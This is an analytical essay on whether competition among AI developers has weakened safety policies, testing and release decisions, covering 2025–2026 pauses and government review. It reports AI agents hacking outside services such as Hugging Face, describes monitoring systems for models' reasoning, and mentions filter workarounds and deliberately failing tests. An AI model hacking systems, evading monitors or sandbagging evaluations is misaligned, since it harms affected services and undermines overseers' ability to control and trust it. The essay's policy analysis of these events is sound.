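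Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not provide adequate safeguards: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and argue that its contribution to the risk was small, or drop the promise openly and disclose more. They prefer the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also value the Risk Reports, which no other frontier developer matched at the time.

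Williams and Freund raise serious objections, though. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since a report admitting to high risk would cause less outcry than a broken commitment. Anthropic also sets its own goals and decides what to redact. It could have committed to minimum safety staffing, or to board approval before releasing its most capable models, without giving up much. And if the problem really is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

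Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in the spring, and in November it paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company can evidently hold back without its old promise, so doubts that it would ever pause now look too strong. But because the decision is voluntary, the public has no commitment to point to when the company chooses not to pause.

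### The first threshold crossed under the new rules

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to its highest threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company disclosed in a November 10, 2026 filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it.

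A developer can meet the threshold by making two years' worth of AI progress in one, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the speedup and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic had revised this definition on July 8 to clarify that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Its August Risk Report, which covered models as of July 15, put the acceleration at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate only just below double, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

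The nonprofit METR, which saw the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from one set of Anthropic's figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

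Version 3 was supposed to make Anthropic more willing to declare a threshold crossed, and the November filing is some evidence that it did. Anthropic declared this about four months after METR thinks the crossing may have happened, which is not a long delay for something so hard to measure. But the public could not check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Competition had made the company less willing to disclose information, which was the main thing it had offered in place of the promise to pause.

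Crossing the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this level calls for security research, record-keeping, alignment tests and external review. Anthropic would have to delay as the leading developer only if there were clear evidence that no competitor was close, which seems unlikely while OpenAI is releasing models of similar strength. When Anthropic paused general releases later in November, it presented the pause as a choice.

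### When every developer adds only a little

A competitor clause usually relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. A developer that judges releases by marginal risk can release a model even when the total risk is high.

Suppose four developers follow the rule that no release may add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The chance starts at 2%, and each developer releases three models in a year, each adding the full point. By the end of the year the chance is 14%, even though all twelve releases complied with the rule. A 5% limit on the total chance would have blocked the fourth release and every one after it.

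The risk can even disappear from every developer's calculations. If one badly protected model is enough to give terrorists all the help they need, and three developers each expect the other two to release one, each can truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk. Yet together they create a danger that would not exist if all three held back.

Developers are sometimes right to judge a release by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives its users of the benefits. But a developer may assume that a rival will release such a model regardless, when its own restraint could have influenced the rival's decision.

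Anthropic now has special rules for cases where it thinks the industry's total risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own models would add little to that risk. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make the argument more visible, but they do not limit how high the total risk can go.

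Other developers had made their safeguards depend on rivals' behavior before Anthropic's rewrite. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, it would have to confirm the release, announce the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition requires little if the rival's safeguards are weak. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 80%, OpenAI could drop to 85% and still meet it, so the main limit would be the condition on overall risk.

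Google DeepMind was less specific. In February 2025 it described the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic drew much the same distinction between what the industry should do and what it would do alone. Its version was more detailed and more controversial because it was withdrawing a firmer promise.

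Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if the company could not reduce the risk enough. A model that gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere would not meet that description, so a rival's release could keep a later Meta model below the threshold. Meta therefore didn't need a separate exception for rivals' releases.

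### How well have companies kept their other commitments?

In July 2023 the White House also announced eight voluntary commitments from AI developers, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations. Sixteen companies eventually signed up. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

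A zero there means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, not that it had no security. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses. The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how often companies break their word. They also provide almost no evidence about release dates, because none of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model that failed its tests.

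At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic later refused to make its strongest safeguards unconditional, which seems to conflict with that agreement.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve AI companies published, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make it pause development. The grades cover only the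 documents, so a company would score well for an excellent framework even if it ignored it, and badly for a vague one even if its staff were careful.

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks. The grades depend on the experts' judgment, and the institute, which chose the indicators, campaigns for slower AI development. The grades were published less than three months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic earned its C+ while the policy still included the promise to pause.

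## Has competition cut safety work or brought releases forward?

Developers under competitive pressure might give safety work a smaller share of their staff, computing power and money, or leave less time for testing before a release. Release dates are public, but developers disclose very little about what they devote to safety.

### How much do developers invest in safety?

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety work, saying it was dedicating 20% of what it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that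 month Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people, reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

Those people may have heard only one side of a dispute over resources, but their accounts are specific and fit with Leike's. Competition is a plausible cause. Serving ChatGPT's users and training the next model required chips that the safety team also wanted. A company without rivals would have faced the same choice, but it could have made customers wait with less fear of losing them.

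Read literally, the promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power and sets aside 20 of them for safety over four years, or five a year. If the company is using 1,000 units a year by the fourth year, it can keep its promise while using only 0.5% of that year's total for safety.

In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure, this time for the computing power needed to monitor models. The company had begun using AI models to watch other models during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If those models accounted for 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring them would add 6% to its total computing use. The 20% figure from 2023 measured something else, so the two together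 don't show that safety investment has held steady.

A company that wanted to publish a total would have to decide what counts as safety work. A company with 1,000 technical employees might have 40 who study alignment, 30 who test models for dangerous abilities, 50 who build filters against misuse and 100 who keep intruders out of its systems. It could truthfully say that 4% of its technical staff work on safety, counting only the alignment researchers, or 22%, counting all four groups. The security staff stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but they also protect trade secrets, and a company with no interest in public safety would employ many of them anyway. Training work is also hard to classify, because a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell.

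Anthropic's chief executive writes in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he has not given a figure (Amodei, 2026). He counts informing the public and arguing for regulation among those efforts, as well as research. Anthropic's sale of shares does not oblige it to give one, because US accounting rules require a listed company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. The company's offering documents list $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, but these don't show how much goes to safety either, because the same machines can train a model, serve customers or run safety tests.

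Changes in staffing are easier to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that over several months Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group came from three teams that keep the company competitive. These teams work on pretraining, in which a model first learns from an enormous body of data; reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results; and inference, which means running the finished model.

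Moving a hundred people from those teams to safety work also slows capability work, so a developer gives up more than it would by hiring a hundred new safety researchers. How much more depends on the size of the teams. A hundred people would be a fifth of a group of 500 and a twentieth of a group of 2,000. Engineers who are expert at making models run fast will also need some time before they can contribute much to alignment.

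OpenAI also gave safety work more priority that summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company increased the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. When OpenAI had to move research into more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment work first.

Both leading developers therefore increased safety investment in the second half of 2026 while competing hard. This counts against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which competition steadily displaces safety work. Safety's share of spending may still have fallen, because other spending was growing too. If a company doubles its safety budget while tripling its total budget, the share falls by a third. Both companies had also just had alarming security incidents, and they might have invested even more without competition.

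### Tests that took days

The strongest reports of hurried testing concern OpenAI. Citing eight people familiar with the testing, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and one person who took part said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

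Her sources blamed competition. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI were then trying to catch or overtake OpenAI. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR, one of the outside groups with access to o3, wrote that it had carried out its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. A model may fail a test of a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because the testers haven't yet found the right way to prompt it. With less time, testers are more likely to miss an ability the model has, so the errors in short evaluations mostly make models look safer than they are.

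Automation is a fair explanation for why a fixed set of questions takes less time than it used to, but not for why METR expected to find more with further effort. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests, and reasonable evidence that it learned less as a result. The evidence that competition was the cause is weaker because it depends on what unnamed insiders believed. No internal schedule or message made public so far shows managers cutting a test because of a rival's launch.

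Google was more direct about its motives. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days. Google published the first safety document, a short model card, about three weeks after the release. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety but had not published a card because the release was experimental. She also said that Google was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

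Managers rarely connect the pace of releases to competition so openly. But Google postponed only the report, and if Doshi was right about the tests, the model had gone through them on time. Even so, for three weeks people were using a model whose safety nobody outside Google could assess, and the label "experimental" made little difference to anyone who relied on its answers.

The time allowed for outside testing did not keep shrinking after that. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, which was longer than some testers had with o3 but far less than the six months for GPT-4. One organization's experience in one field is weak evidence of a trend, and a more capable model also takes longer to explore.

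### Withholding a finished model

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, although many other customers would have paid for it. The partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

Restricting the release meant giving up sales for a while and giving rivals time to catch up, so it is evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a general release. But the size of the jump in capabilities suggests that Anthropic had a comfortable lead, and a company with such a lead risks less by waiting than one whose rival is a week behind. The restricted release may also have had commercial advantages, since it drew attention to the model, appealed to the large companies that became partners, and needed less computing power than a general release.

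Anthropic eventually released a model of this kind to the public. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, among the company's publicly available models. General customers therefore waited at most seven months for a Mythos model. The effect on safety depends on how much of the vulnerable software the partners repaired in that time and how much Anthropic's filters improved.

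Mowshowitz warns against treating such a decision as typical. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company's own interests, and that circumstances occasionally force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked several services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining research piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

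The pressure grew on August 7, when OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra, which had played no part in the hack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. This commitment probably had some influence on the pause, although OpenAI was already planning to rewrite the framework.

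OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also paused its largest planned training run, with no announced end date, and used smaller runs to look for evidence that the models were behaving as intended. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI continued to work on products for customers.

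OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and to monitor more of its research. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

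OpenAI writes that all of this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the delays. For a company of OpenAI's size, delaying its largest training run was surely the greater loss.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after it found that the model might be "Critical". Four weeks may have been enough to put the necessary protections in place, or the company might have taken longer if it had no rivals. The length of any delay is also uncertain, because OpenAI had not announced a planned release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only that the pause could push the release back.

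OpenAI still had stronger systems despite the pause. According to Axios, within a week of the launch the company announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A developer can hold back one training run for safety while using a more advanced model internally than any it sells.

Anthropic also paused some training, though it seemed at first to be taking the opposite course. In mid-August it published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging and said this might put their releases on different schedules. Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks later. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports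 that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July.

The two pauses probably overlapped, so each company likely lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. There is no sign that they coordinated. Each had its own security failures, and a shared problem can make competitors slow down at the same time without any agreement. Outsiders took weeks to learn that Anthropic had paused, so the public record of delays is almost certainly incomplete.

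A week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, writes that Altman was considering whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though getting them to agree might be difficult. A company can more easily favor a joint pause when its newest model is already on sale.

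### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

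Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could do more testing. It would wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research into stronger ones. Customers did not lose access to anything. Rojas points out that the new models the company had released in September, October and November all stayed on sale.

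Amodei presents the six-week delay as a large sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic were three months ahead, it could lose about half its lead by waiting six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller figure from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan borrowed. In the group's modeling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

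The group uses a computer model of how AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. It runs the model with and without a given restriction and compares the dates on which AI reaches certain levels of ability. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the results span a wide range, and the figure of two to three days is the middle of that range. For Anthropic's delay, the group assumed that research continued while the training run was on hold.

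That assumption accounts for most of the reduction from 42 days, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers continue at their normal speed during the delay, then start the training run in January with whatever better methods they have found. They lose only the help that the new model would have given them in the meantime. If that model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set them back about two and a half days.

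Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, it makes up more than 90%. Amodei may be referring to the delay in Anthropic's next model, while the forecasters are estimating the delay in AI becoming dangerous. If he also means the latter, they disagree about how much progress comes from large training runs and how much from the research between them. Outsiders have little data on that.

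Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, even though it is shorter. In the model, keeping up the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait would recur with every new frontier model, and it directly interrupts the process of using one model to help build the next. These estimates assume that Anthropic keeps up the wait, but the company has described it only as an experiment and hasn't committed to continuing it.

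The two-to-three-day figure also doesn't measure how much the delay improved safety. If more than 100 additional people spend six weeks on security and alignment, the next model may be much harder to steal when training begins, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. A developer could also waste a six-month delay. Lifland's group would prefer an early pause in AI research itself, which may affect how it judges smaller steps but does not make its arithmetic wrong.

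Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The question is reasonable because Anthropic had released two new models three weeks before the announcement. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be outrageous, and that someone inside the company would expose it.

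That reply has some force, more so now that the company is listed, because its chief executive takes a legal risk if he misleads investors about its plans. But he could be telling the truth about a move from November to January even if part of the gap was convenient. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the original training schedule and what Anthropic's computers did in December, both of which embedded evaluators could check.

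Another commenter suggested that Anthropic had less to lose by delaying, because American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to copy their models' abilities and safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. This is a guess, but it fits the theory that developers wait when they expect to lose little by it. If the guess is right, Anthropic's delay is evidence of how much competition matters, because the company slowed down when competitive pressure eased.

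Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. This counts against the argument that AI investors will not tolerate delay. It is not strong evidence that they reward caution, though, because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some buyers may have cared more about that than about the delay.

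### What else could explain the dates?

Better tools can fully explain shorter tests only if testers still check for the same things in fewer days. That is probably true of some tests, because software can now run and grade thousands of questions that people used to handle. Other tests, such as Anthropic's laboratory trials of how much its models help people with biological work, can't go much faster. A developer that drops the slow tests and relies on the quick ones can report that it has become more efficient, but it will have stopped looking for anything that only the slow tests could find.

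Smaller updates are another reason to test each release for less time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, it could not have tested each version for six months, and perhaps did not need to if the earlier results still applied. But eight updates that each make a model 10% more capable would together more than double its capability, without any single update looking large enough to need a full examination. A small change in the version number also doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it scrapped.

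Companies can also hold a product back for commercial reasons. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro service because demand for Astra was straining its supply of computing power. Siddiqui reported this alongside the possible safety pause, but the shortage had nothing to do with safety. It does show that safety work competes with paying customers for computing power, since when chips are scarce, those used for extra monitoring can't be used to serve customers.

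The companies' plans to sell shares may also have affected their timing, though it is hard to say in which direction. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for share offerings when they dealt with their incidents that summer. A new model helps show investors that a company is growing, but a second hack just before the offering could ruin the sale. A company thinking only of its share price might therefore have paused in August and released in September, much as OpenAI did.

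The timing of rival launches can also be misleading evidence of whether competition brought a release forward. Anthropic released two models on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. But OpenAI was already preparing its release before Anthropic's launch, since SecureBio had received access to the OpenAI model on October 26. Anthropic's launch could have moved the final date by a few days at most. Or OpenAI might have known or guessed that the launch was coming, in which case competition affected its schedule much earlier and the public dates don't show it.

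People inside the companies say that competitive pressure exists, including the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their testimony is valuable evidence of how the choice looks from inside, but it does not identify a test that a company shortened or a launch that it moved. The signatories also wanted governments to act, and the case for that is stronger if no company can slow down by itself.

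The companies also see benefits in competition. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI benefits from that argument, but an earlier release can be good for users, and the public gains when a rival ends a needless delay.

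Restraint is probably overrepresented among the decisions that outsiders know about, so counting the cases on each side would be a poor way to weigh them. Companies have good reason to announce delays made for safety, as Anthropic did in an essay by its chief executive, and to keep quiet about tests they cut short. OpenAI's shorter tests became public because people talked to a reporter. Some restraint also goes unreported for a while, as Anthropic's summer pause did.

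The lengths of the delays suggest that competition may limit how long developers wait more than it stops them from waiting. OpenAI paused training on its next models for two weeks, Anthropic paused for several weeks in the summer, and Anthropic's later delay was to last at least six weeks. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, so a company could take any of these pauses and remain competitive. The longest restriction, on Mythos-class models, came when Anthropic seems to have had an unusually large lead. Four cases are too few to establish this pattern, and OpenAI's largest training run had no announced end date, so it could turn out to be an exception.

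## How do governments speed up or hold back releases?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, 2026. At the US government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners instead, and everyone else waited until July 9. This thirteen-day delay is easier to measure than most delays that companies chose themselves, because outsiders rarely learn of planned release dates that companies miss.

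The government had spent the seventeen months before this request removing rules it thought would slow AI companies down. In the month of the request, it also told its security agencies to adopt frontier models faster.

### An order that asks for thirty days

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of very powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. He moved back toward official testing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. He was due to sign a new order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the postponement followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows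 voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump was worried such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed on June 2 gives officials up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in a leaked draft.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes how the review should work. Security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials help choose those partners, partly so that organizations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

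The 30 days therefore end when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer that gave officials a model on September 1 might give it to partners on October 1 and still be weeks away from a general release.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Just Security, a legal forum, points out that to make private companies obtain a permit, the president would need a new law or a power that Congress had already granted. The June order avoids this problem by making the review voluntary, and one clause rules out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Another clause denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

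The order's test covers only hacking, so a model that could deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon could avoid review if it was not good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. It also warns that developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find a model's dangers.

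Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI for national security. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA, which helps decide which models need a closer look, is therefore also one of the agencies told to adopt advanced models quickly.

### Two models withdrawn

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong filters and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models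 for everyone.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's filters. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to fix anything, and that in their first call officials asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes but gave no details.

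Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. This argument from marginal risk is fair here because the weaker models were already available. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, while the officials published no evidence for their more alarming description.

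The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which lets it confidentially notify a single company that it needs a license to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce's letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

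It is also unclear whether a model's answer to a question counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable users see the model's answers but never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on millions of these answers, a practice called distillation. But export rules don't treat sharing a finished computer program with a foreigner as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from the program.

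The administration had weakened its own position a year earlier, in May 2025, by rescinding a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category covering model weights. A legal technology company sued over the Fable controls on June 23, and the Commerce Department withdrew them a week later.

The models came back in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for almost three weeks.

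Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The computer security news site CyberScoop expects this to make Fable harder to use for defensive work. Anthropic says government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, withdrawing the model probably improved safety only slightly.

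### A request that OpenAI accepted

Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, without invoking any law. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI initially gave access to 20 partners, and Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

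OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, its announcement of the flagship version, the company wrote that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks.

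CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He did not describe them, so the public can't tell whether the thirteen-day wait led to important repairs to the safeguards or small adjustments to the launch plan.

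Officials also disagreed in public about whether they were approving releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said decisions on timing rested entirely with the companies. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire, a government contracting site.

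### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to agree on a voluntary framework for these reviews. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It then showed the framework to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out smaller companies and those that release open models.

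The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It received 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, judging by *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). By November, the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

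The order classifies the government's hacking test and the threshold. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew every question could train a model to fail on purpose, and the questions might also help attackers. The order doesn't classify the rest of the framework, such as how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can object, and publishing those details would not help attackers.

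The government had already begun to disclose less about its testing in June, when it reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### Is this a licensing system?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He asks which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning research group where he works. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the export controls on Anthropic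 changed the meaning of every later request. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government took a rival's best model off the market.

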